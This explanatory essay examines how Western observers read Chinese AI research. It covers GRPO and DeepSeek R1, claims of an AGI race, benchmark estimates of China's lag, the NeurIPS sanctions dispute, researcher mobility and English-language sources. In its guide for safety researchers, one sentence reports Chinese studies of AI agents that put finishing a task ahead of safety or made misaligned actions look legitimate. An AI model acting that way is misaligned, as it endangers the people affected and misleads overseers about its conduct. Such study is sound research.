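Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in small steps and with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

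PPO, the standard method at the time, normally needs a second large model to estimate how well the first is likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. This saves a lot of memory, which is particularly useful to a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants.

The first results were good but not spectacular. In the 2024 paper, reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that the training mostly made the model give correct answers more consistently, without adding much to its abilities. A Western researcher who read the paper that spring could reasonably have taken GRPO for a way to save memory.

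Alibaba, another Chinese company, used GRPO for its Qwen2.5-Math models in September 2024, before the method became famous. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that publishes its training methods, still used PPO for its Tülu 3 models that November. It switched to GRPO for an update in early 2025. Its researchers may have known about GRPO and preferred PPO, so this doesn't prove that they had overlooked it.

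DeepSeek's R1 model changed their minds and most other people's. It came out on 20 January 2025 with a paper in English describing an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained with GRPO and simple automatic checks on its answers. During training, R1-Zero's score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Hugging Face added GRPO to its popular training library the same month, and researchers in many countries began trying to reproduce the result.

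OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, but it kept its method secret. GRPO was one part of a published recipe that worked at scale. Western researchers underrated a Chinese paper, but for most of 2024 they had only modest evidence that it was important. They adopted GRPO within weeks of seeing R1's strong results, which suggests they hadn't dismissed it for being Chinese.

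Investors swung from inattention to alarm. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Much of the excitement was about a training cost of about $5.6 million. Many people who repeated this figure took it for the full cost of matching OpenAI. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier in the English technical report for V3, the model underneath R1, and had stated in the next sentence that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

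People still disagree about how important R1 was. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Lu translated an editorial from the Beijing Cultural Review, a platform for Chinese intellectuals. Its editors called DeepSeek's rise "a historic event" that had disproved the idea that progress depends on vast capital, and said its open models had quickly entered schools, hospitals and factories. Ding, introducing the translation, warned that some of the editorial's comparisons were too crude, and added that Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy too. At the other extreme, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for "any economically valuable work", and that the first open models to do a large share of such work arrived in mid-2026. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but they are right that R1's fame in January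 2025 was little evidence of how useful it was.

### The commission and the race to AGI

In November 2024, between the GRPO paper and R1, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as a system that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data centre companies and top priority for AI in defence supply chains.

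Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Within days the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had offered little evidence for this in a report of several hundred pages. Much of what it wrote about Chinese AI concerned military uses, chips and industrial policy. These matter to American security, but a country can pursue them without trying to build AGI.

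Better evidence was available, most of it in Chinese. It included the Politburo's 2023 statement on *tongyong rengong zhineng* and the documents that Hannas and Chang had studied at CSET. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese business publication that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. ChinaTalk published an English translation that November.

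An analyst could have concluded from these sources that some Chinese companies and scientists wanted AGI and that officials were interested in more general systems. None of the sources showed that the state was running a crash programme to build AGI first. To support that claim, the commission would have needed evidence such as a central budget, orders to pool the country's scarce chips, or a deadline. Secret evidence may exist, but the public could not assess it.

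R1 appeared two months later and seemed to many people to vindicate the commission. It showed that a private Chinese company could come close to the American frontier, but it was little evidence of what the government planned. The five-year plan of March 2026 cautiously promised to explore the subject but didn't announce a race.

Other critics thought the recommendation was dangerous even if the race was real. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argued that an American Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke China into sabotaging it or starting a race of its own. Schmidt's 2017 forecast had helped popularise the idea that America was about to lose the race.

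### How far behind Chinese models are now

After the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, many observers concluded that the American lead in AI was over. Gordon (2026) reported Moonshot's statement that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that American leaders had taken comfort from estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the lead was six to eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, was more cautious and put the new gap at perhaps three to five months.

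These figures usually look backwards, counting the months since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese one does now. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, calculates the lag by treating models like pupils and tasks like exam questions:

*probability of solving a task = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)*

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability. It used this method for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and again for a model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

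*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares two indexes for Kimi K3. The index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. For Epoch's index, the blogger estimated a preliminary score from the first benchmark results.

| Chinese model | Tests used | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks (CAISI) | about 2 |
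| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI's benchmarks (CAISI) | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI's benchmarks, all subjects (CAISI) | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI's benchmarks, hacking only (CAISI) | about 4 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch index, preliminary (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The GLM-5.2 figures are the time between its release and that of the American model CAISI found most similar.

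The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro. On problems from a university-run mathematics contest for high-school students, it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them well. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Because PortBench is private, DeepSeek could not have trained on it or left it out after seeing a bad score. CAISI's overall rating for GPT-5.5 was 460 points higher than DeepSeek's. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

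CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make its estimate of eight months more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

Kimi K3's results were similarly uneven. The Decoder reported that it was the first Chinese model to rank first in a contest in which people judge web page designs. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software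 flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

The Artificial Analysis figure of 1.2 to 1.6 months comes from the ages of two American models. K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. An estimate like this depends heavily on when companies release models. scaling01 fitted trend lines through many releases and estimated a lag of 2.9 months on this index and 6.1 months on Epoch's.

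thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. People who had followed that trend should have expected a model of about this quality in 2026. Much of the shock therefore came from not having paid attention to it.

Converting points into months is also harder than it seems, because the same gap in points represents less time when the frontier is moving faster. SCSP scores Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158, a gap of five points. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would make five points worth about 4.3 months. But it also found that open-weight models in 2026 were on average 8 points and four months behind closed ones. At that rate, five points would be only 2.5 months.

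Some reports give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which the gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. A difference in scores can shrink because China is catching up or because the tests have become too easy for everyone, and it can't be converted into the number of months China is behind.

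A forward-looking lag is the time China will need to match today's best American models. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in about March 2027, a lag of 11 months and roughly double the backward-looking figure for K3. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary from June, judged Chinese models close to or ahead of Western ones in Chinese conversation and in small models that run on a home computer, but expected them to need another one to two years to catch up on long and complex programming tasks. Western readers who saw only Moonshot's announcement would have been more optimistic about Chinese AI than this Chinese writer was.

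DW wrote that China had gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". Epoch's measurements since 2023 never show a lag longer than 14 months, so perceptions of the gap have changed much more than the gap itself.

The July figures are out of date because American companies have released stronger models since. Chinese laboratories have also run into difficulties. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.ai's next flagship model was behind schedule, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. The next day, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projected a possible lag of up to nine months,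 barely longer than the eight months CAISI had measured in spring.

Z.ai was delayed partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Much of the evidence on this practice was public in China. For AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't show whether gains came from distillation or from China's own engineering. This matters for forecasts because, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a lag that depends partly on American models could change if American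 companies slowed down.

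## How do politics and law keep researchers apart?

Western and Chinese researchers could clear up some of these misjudgements by talking to each other, but sanctions, visa rules and secrecy laws make it harder for them to meet. In March 2026 a mistake about sanctions nearly drove Chinese authors away from NeurIPS.

### The NeurIPS dispute

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook for authors submitting papers to its December conference. An American foundation runs NeurIPS and has to obey American sanctions, so the handbook ruled out submissions from sanctioned institutions. It linked to a search tool from the US Treasury's sanctions office. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explained that this tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS is required to follow.

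The tool combines several lists with very different effects. The list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) bars Americans from almost all dealings with the people and organisations on it. Another list names Chinese companies that the US government links to the military or surveillance, including Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. It only bars Americans from trading in those companies' shares and other securities. Anyone who searched for "Huawei" got a match and could reasonably conclude that Huawei's researchers were no longer welcome.

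By 26 March, Caixin Global (2026) had reported that senior researchers had resigned and that the China Computer Federation wanted its members to disengage unless the rule changed. According to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), the federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged members not to submit papers or do academic work for NeurIPS. Some people outside China joined in, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who announced that she wouldn't review papers that year, although the policy didn't affect her personally.

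On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. Under the narrower rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference can't accept papers from Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), or from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one, because peer review and publishing count as services under American law.

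The SDN list is broader than the apology suggested. The apology described it as a list for terrorists and drug traffickers, according to The Wire China, but in January 2025, for example, the Treasury added Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company that it linked to hacking. A few Chinese organisations are therefore still barred from NeurIPS, but the big AI companies are not.

A blog post, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), attributes the reversal to China's leverage over the conference. The timing fits, and a conference with so many Chinese authors had a strong reason to act quickly. But NeurIPS said the corrected rule matched its policy in earlier years. If so, Chinese pressure probably sped up the correction without winning any new concession.

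The Transmitter found a precedent from 2004, when the same sanctions office withdrew a ruling that had required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under embargo, such as Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, wanted to know whether NeurIPS had asked for a waiver this time. He and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory were open to moving conferences out of the United States. That would make visas easier for some people, but NeurIPS would still be subject to American sanctions as long as its foundation stayed in San Diego.

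### What happened after the apology

CAST kept its penalties, but they were milder than many reports implied. CAST's *Statement* (2026) bars authors from listing NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements when applying for CAST-funded projects. CAST says it still recognises the papers' academic influence if China's national societies evaluate them fairly. So a professor in Nanjing could still use such a paper to seek promotion if her university agreed. CAST also redirected its NeurIPS travel money to domestic conferences and to international ones it considers respectful of Chinese scholars.

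Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of NeurIPS 2026 papers or attendance by country, so the boycott's effect is still uncertain. A rough calculation shows that Chinese authors didn't all stay away. About 41% of authors in a sample from NeurIPS 2025, described below, worked in China. If authors in China wrote the same share of that year's 5,290 main-track papers, researchers elsewhere wrote about 3,100. Researchers outside China would have had to write two and a half times as many in 2026 to account for all 7,896 papers.

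A partial boycott is harder to rule out. NeurIPS grew by 49% in 2026, while ICML nearly doubled, from 3,260 papers to 6,352 (Sokolov and Kogan). Researchers had submitted their ICML papers before the dispute began. The difference in growth could reflect a loss of Chinese papers at NeurIPS or stricter selection. When NeurIPS figures by country appear, China's share should be compared with its share at ICML, since both conferences draw on the same growing field.

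The programme shows no sign of a break. NetEase lists Liu Tieyan of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing as the first invited speaker in Sydney. The lecture, on 8 December, is about how AI systems can learn from experience in industry. Sokolov and Kogan put attendance at about 35,000 across Sydney and the satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris, which the organisers added to make the conference easier to reach. There is still no good evidence that authors moved their papers to Chinese conferences.

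### Two poles of AI research

The dispute lasted four days, but China and the United States had been drifting apart in AI research for two decades. Gallo and colleagues, who studied citations between the two countries, also studied co-authorship. They collected 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and, for each pair of countries, counted the papers their researchers wrote together each year.

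A raw count is hard to interpret because large countries collaborate more with everyone. Gallo and colleagues therefore built a null model using maximum entropy, a method that fixes a few facts and makes everything else as random as possible. They fixed each country's total of joint papers and its number of partner countries, both on average, and left to chance which countries worked together. They generated 500 random networks for each year and calculated:

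*z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks*

A negative z means that two countries collaborate less than their overall habits would predict. For China and the United States, z was negative and fell further between 2000 and 2021, for both joint papers and citations. The actual numbers rose throughout, and since 2008 the two countries have written more AI papers together than any other pair, but the expected numbers rose faster.

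In this null model, the standard deviation for two large, well-connected countries is about as big as the average. If the random networks contain 10,000 US–China papers on average, a real figure of 6,000 gives a z of about −0.4, and no joint papers at all would give only about −1. For this pair, z is therefore roughly the shortfall as a fraction of the average, and it wouldn't become more negative just because everyone was publishing more. The shortfall can also never reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for statistical significance. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with an adjustment for this large random variation, and the divergence became stronger.

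It is less clear that politics caused the gap. It was already widening in the 2000s, long before the trade war or the first American controls on AI chips. By the same measure, most of the largest producers of AI research were also moving away from one another, including the biggest countries in the European Union, which have no sanctions on each other. A country that finds many new partners will spread its joint papers more thinly, and the model will show a growing gap with its old partners. The model also ignores distance and language, so it predicts more collaboration between the United States and China than is plausible.

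Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found a more recent turning point in an analysis of 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She told The Wire China that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Gallo and colleagues' count of joint papers was still rising in 2021, but they used a different database, and the article doesn't make clear whether Zhang's peak is in the number of papers or their share. A 2019 peak fits the American crackdown on research ties that began in 2018, but it fits the pandemic equally well, since China closed its borders in March 2020 and didn't fully reopen them until January 2023.

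Other countries have taken different sides, or none. The groups below show how their collaboration and citation with each pole changed between 2000 and 2021, relative to the null model.

| Change from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the US, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

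These trends don't amount to alliances. India, for instance, has moved away from the United States but still works with it more than the model predicts. In the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries, while China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan.

A researcher in Boston who doesn't know anyone in Beijing may know someone in Paris or Toronto who does. But the data end in 2021, and since then at least Canada has made it harder for its researchers to work with some Chinese institutions. In 2024, its government stopped giving federal research grants in sensitive fields, including AI, to projects whose researchers have ties to any of about a hundred named institutions, most of them Chinese.

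### Restrictions on the American side

One of the most direct barriers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to use civilian technology for military purposes. Undergraduates are exempt. President Biden kept the order, and it was still in force in November 2026, when Damien Ma of Carnegie China called for its repeal in the Washington Post, according to Phoenix New Media's *Nearly 60% of the World's Top AI Talent Took First Degrees in China* (2026).

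The policy on other Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025, the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some, including those in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. That September, he introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which companies and universities use to hire foreign specialists. Chinese students choosing between doctoral programmes have to guess what the rules will be when they graduate.

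The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, has had lasting effects. It mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over undisclosed ties to China, but they dropped the case a year later. Around the time the programme ended, the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 65% were worried about collaborating with China. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

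Funding rules add to the caution. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes from federally funded projects. It also requires universities to report to the National Science Foundation any financial support of $50,000 or more from China. In December 2024 the American and Chinese governments renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement, but limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI.

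An American professor can still legally write most AI papers with a colleague at Tsinghua, because American export rules exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish openly. Even so, Mengye Ren of New York University told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries and that people worried about even giving talks at Chinese universities. Publication data contradict his claim about collaborations, taken literally, but he is probably right that people are worried. A computer scientist at a large public university, who asked the magazine not to name him, said that "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe. He also found it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

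European visa restrictions, like American ones, can keep Chinese researchers away from conferences. For the IJCAI conference in Bremen in August 2026, 669 registrations came from China, slightly more than from Germany, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls. An Bo, a senior organiser, told him that German visa officers in Guangzhou had refused many applications. Authors in China had submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, so some researchers with accepted papers could not present them in person. The next IJCAI is in Kyoto, and the organisers are considering programme changes to help more Chinese researchers take part.

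### Restrictions on the Chinese side

In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That October, The Straits Times mentioned reports that the authorities had restricted travel for some DeepSeek employees. The government has not published a travel rule for AI staff, so it is hard to know how many people are affected or whether officials are advising them not to travel or ordering them not to.

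China's state secrets law requires people who handle such secrets to get official approval before going abroad, and it limits their travel and employment for a time after they leave the job. A revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", a loosely defined category of information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Most AI researchers don't handle state secrets, but someone in a university laboratory with defence contracts might, and may be unsure what they can discuss at a conference abroad.

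Data laws mostly affect joint projects. The Data Security Law of 2021 and the rules that followed it require a government security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad. They were also part of the background to CNKI closing its theses to foreign readers. In March 2024 the internet regulator relaxed the system so that data from academic cooperation are exempt if they include no personal information or important data. A joint paper on a new training algorithm should therefore be easy to do, but a joint study of Chinese hospital records could need months of paperwork.

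China's internet controls also block Google Scholar and YouTube, where many conferences and laboratories post their talks. Hugging Face has been inaccessible from the mainland since 2023, even though Chinese companies release their models there. Many researchers get around the blocks with VPNs or domestic copies of the sites. The controls are a daily nuisance for Chinese readers of Western work, but they don't explain why Western researchers overlook Chinese papers.

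At the same time, the Chinese government wants foreign scientists to come. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), republished from the New York Times, describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. Xie told CNN that Chinese universities saw American research cuts, visa costs and political pressure on universities as "a gift from Trump" that would help them recruit.

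### Who moves, and in which direction

The same New York Times article reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one person had made the opposite journey, a figure that spread widely in October 2026. The original study did not measure how many people leave China each year for every one who arrives, although the figure is easy to read that way.

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Ma and Binyi Yang, examined more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025. It defined their origin as the country of their first degree. The ratio compares people of Chinese origin who work in the United States with people of American origin who work in China. Someone who left Beijing for Stanford in 2005 counts the same as someone who left in 2024, so the ratio describes where researchers have ended up over whole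 careers.

The percentages that Ma and Yang published, together with an older figure for 2022, imply that the sample had roughly 1,500 people in the first group and 50 in the second. Some of those 50 may be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then went home. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but the fall to 30 to 1 isn't strong evidence of a trend, because the 2022 edition used a much smaller sample. It included so few American-educated researchers in China that one or two more would have changed the ratio a great deal.

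Other changes are large enough to be more convincing.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a first degree in China, still work there | 57% | 69% |

The Carnegie Endowment had earlier followed a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019 to find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving America. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that, of 100 in the sample who worked at American organisations, 87 were still in the United States by 2025, ten had gone back to China and three had moved elsewhere. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the study, called this "honestly quite surprising".

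These findings suggest that the main change is in who leaves China. Established researchers in California have largely stayed, while more young graduates start their careers in Shenzhen or Beijing. Ma and Yang think the reasons are probably China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but their data can't show which matters more. If jobs are the main reason, repealing Proclamation 10043 would bring back fewer students than the proclamation's critics hope.

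DeepSeek, for example, relies on people who never left China. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China, and that most of those who had trained in the United States returned home. This doesn't contradict the Carnegie result, because the Hoover study began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, and most American-trained researchers would have joined that group by returning home.

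China has had much less success in attracting foreigners. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that China's special visas and grants had not brought in many researchers. In Ma and Yang's sample, probably not many more than 100 of the roughly 4,200 people who worked in China had a first degree from abroad, compared with about two thirds of those who worked in the United States. An American laboratory is therefore likely to include people who can read Chinese and still have friends at Tsinghua, whereas few Chinese laboratories have anyone who grew up in the American system.

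### What people learn by meeting

A researcher who stays at home mainly misses out on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people pick up by working together and rarely write down. She can still read papers and download models. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a Singapore-based scholar, as saying of the growing restrictions that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". Li expected famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, but thought students and mid-career engineers would find it harder.

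In 2001, the sociologist Harry Collins documented a case from physics. A group in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and published a remarkably high figure. Western laboratories failed to match it for about twenty years, and many physicists doubted the result. A team in Glasgow repeated the measurement after working with one of the Russians in person. He knew small tricks for hanging the crystal that the papers hadn't explained, and watching him struggle with the equipment convinced the team that the Russians were careful and honest.

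AI researchers can learn from code and model weights much of what physicists would have to learn in person. But code and weights don't show which training runs failed, why a team threw out half its data, or how to tell early that an expensive run is going wrong. A Chinese engineer might tell a colleague these things over dinner in Sydney but would rarely put them in a technical report. Companies also keep some of this knowledge secret, so researchers wouldn't share all of it even if borders were open.

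Meeting other researchers also affects whose papers people notice and believe. That may be why the American-trained chemists in Qiu and colleagues' study seemed to face a smaller citation discount. If fewer Chinese students spend five years in an American laboratory, fewer Americans will recognise the names on Chinese papers ten years later.

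## How can someone who reads no Chinese follow the field?

A Western researcher with no contacts in China can still learn a lot from the few people who read Chinese sources closely and write about them in English. Most of their work is free, but none of them covers the whole field, and one of the best-known guides is out of date.

### Newsletters and translation projects

Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* is a good way to find out what Chinese writers tell each other about AI. Its archive for spring 2026 includes issues on DeepSeek's V4 release, AI surveillance in universities and safety tests by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. About every two months, Ding summarises a batch of Chinese articles and explains who publishes each one, as in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. Readers then vote on which to translate in full. Voting probably favours lively pieces. For example, the combative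 Beijing Cultural Review editorial that Lu translated won by the widest margin Ding had seen.

The main source on safety is Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which comes out roughly every two weeks. Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that has said it takes no government money. Its staff write about regulation, standards, diplomacy and technical safety research, and mostly ignore new products. They also take part in the events they cover. Concordia AI ran a safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, and *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out late partly because the staff had been busy at the AI summit in Paris. This work gives them contacts that few outsiders have, but also a reason to avoid offending those contacts.

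ChinaTalk covers a wider range of topics, from chips to surveillance, and its authors' expertise varies. For example, an undergraduate whose essay had won an award in ChinaTalk's contest co-wrote *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026).

DigiChina and CSET are more useful for official documents. DigiChina often asks several specialists to comment on the same text, so readers can see where they disagree. CSET translates more documents, and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, a search tool for Chinese-language technology news. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) explains that users can browse Scout by topic or sign up for email alerts. The material reflects the interests of American policy analysts, with plenty on chips and industrial policy but little on ordinary research papers. Translations can also be slow to appear. ETO's *OpenClaw takes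 China by storm* (2026), a selection from March to May 2026, included a newly translated press conference from May 2025.

Four volunteers compiled the *China x AI Reference list* and checked it for obvious problems, but they do not endorse every entry. They meant to update it about once a year, but the last update was in June 2025. The list is still a good introduction to how China makes policy, though not to current models.

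| Source | Active as of | Who chooses the material | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinAI | July 2026 | Ding and his readers | Readers, voluntarily |
| AI Safety in China | 29 October 2026 | Concordia AI's staff | Concordia AI |
| ChinaTalk | 22 November 2026 | Its editors | Mainly readers |
| DigiChina | 2026, with its five-year plan forum | Its editors | Stanford University hosts it |
| CSET and ETO Scout | July 2026 | CSET's staff | Largely philanthropic foundations |
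| *China x AI Reference list* | June 2025 | Four volunteers | Nobody |

These sources are less independent than they look. Gabriel Wagner helped compile the reference list and also writes AI Safety in China, and Ding commented on a draft of the list. If three newsletters agree about a Chinese policy, their writers may have read the same article or one another's newsletters.

Among newer projects, the fortnightly China AI Bulletin follows government filings and standards. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* launched a newsletter in July 2026 about how China uses AI to pursue its national strategy. ASPI is a think tank that gets much of its money from Australia's defence department, so its writers are likely to notice different things from Concordia AI's.

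None of these sources regularly covers the thousands of Chinese papers at NeurIPS or ICML. Readers have to look for those themselves.

### A weekly routine

It is best to start with technical reports and code, which are closest to the research and mostly in English, then read a few newsletters, and turn to Chinese sources last. The times below are rough suggestions, in minutes per week.

| Step | Machine learning researcher | Safety researcher | Policy analyst |
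|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical reports, code and weights | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 2. Newsletters in English | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 3. Chinese sources in translation | 20 | 45 | 105 |
| Total | 90 | 120 | 180 |

A machine learning researcher can begin by following the main Chinese developers on Hugging Face. In 2025 Blankvoort listed four technology giants (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi) and six start-ups (Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI). Adding DeepSeek brings the total to eleven accounts.

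A reader doesn't need to read every report in full. The title and contents page of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) show that it is mainly about compressing the KV cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for text it has already read. According to PyTorchKR's summary on a Korean developers' forum, also titled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the cache takes 890 bytes of fast memory per token (a word or part of a word), about a quarter of what the previous version needed. At that size, a million tokens would need about 0.9 gigabytes. If memory is a problem in the reader's own work, it's worth reading that chapter and trying the code. Otherwise, the reader can stop after ten minutes.

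Once a month she could spend the hour on conference papers instead, searching by topic and opening a few from Chinese universities she doesn't know, since Western researchers are most likely to overlook those.

A safety researcher should start with any sections on safety tests in technical reports, then read the latest issue of AI Safety in China and open at least one of the papers it covers. For example, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarised Chinese research on AI agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or made misaligned actions look legitimate. She would need to read the papers to learn which models did this, how often, and under what conditions. With the remaining time, she can search in Chinese for one safety topic, and change the topic every month.

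A policy analyst usually needs to read only the abstract and main results of a technical report. He can then read his Scout alerts, one or two newsletters, and occasional reports from people who have recently been to China, such as the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). More than half of his time should go to the Chinese documents that matter to his work. He should check who issued each one, whether it is binding, and whether it has replaced an earlier version.

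### How to search in Chinese

English search terms mostly find English pages, so a reader first needs to find the terms that Chinese researchers use. A chatbot can suggest several and explain how they differ, but it is safer to copy a term from a Chinese paper that has abstracts in both languages, or to open an English Wikipedia article and switch to the Chinese version. The reader can then search for each term and translate the first page of results to check whether they are on topic.

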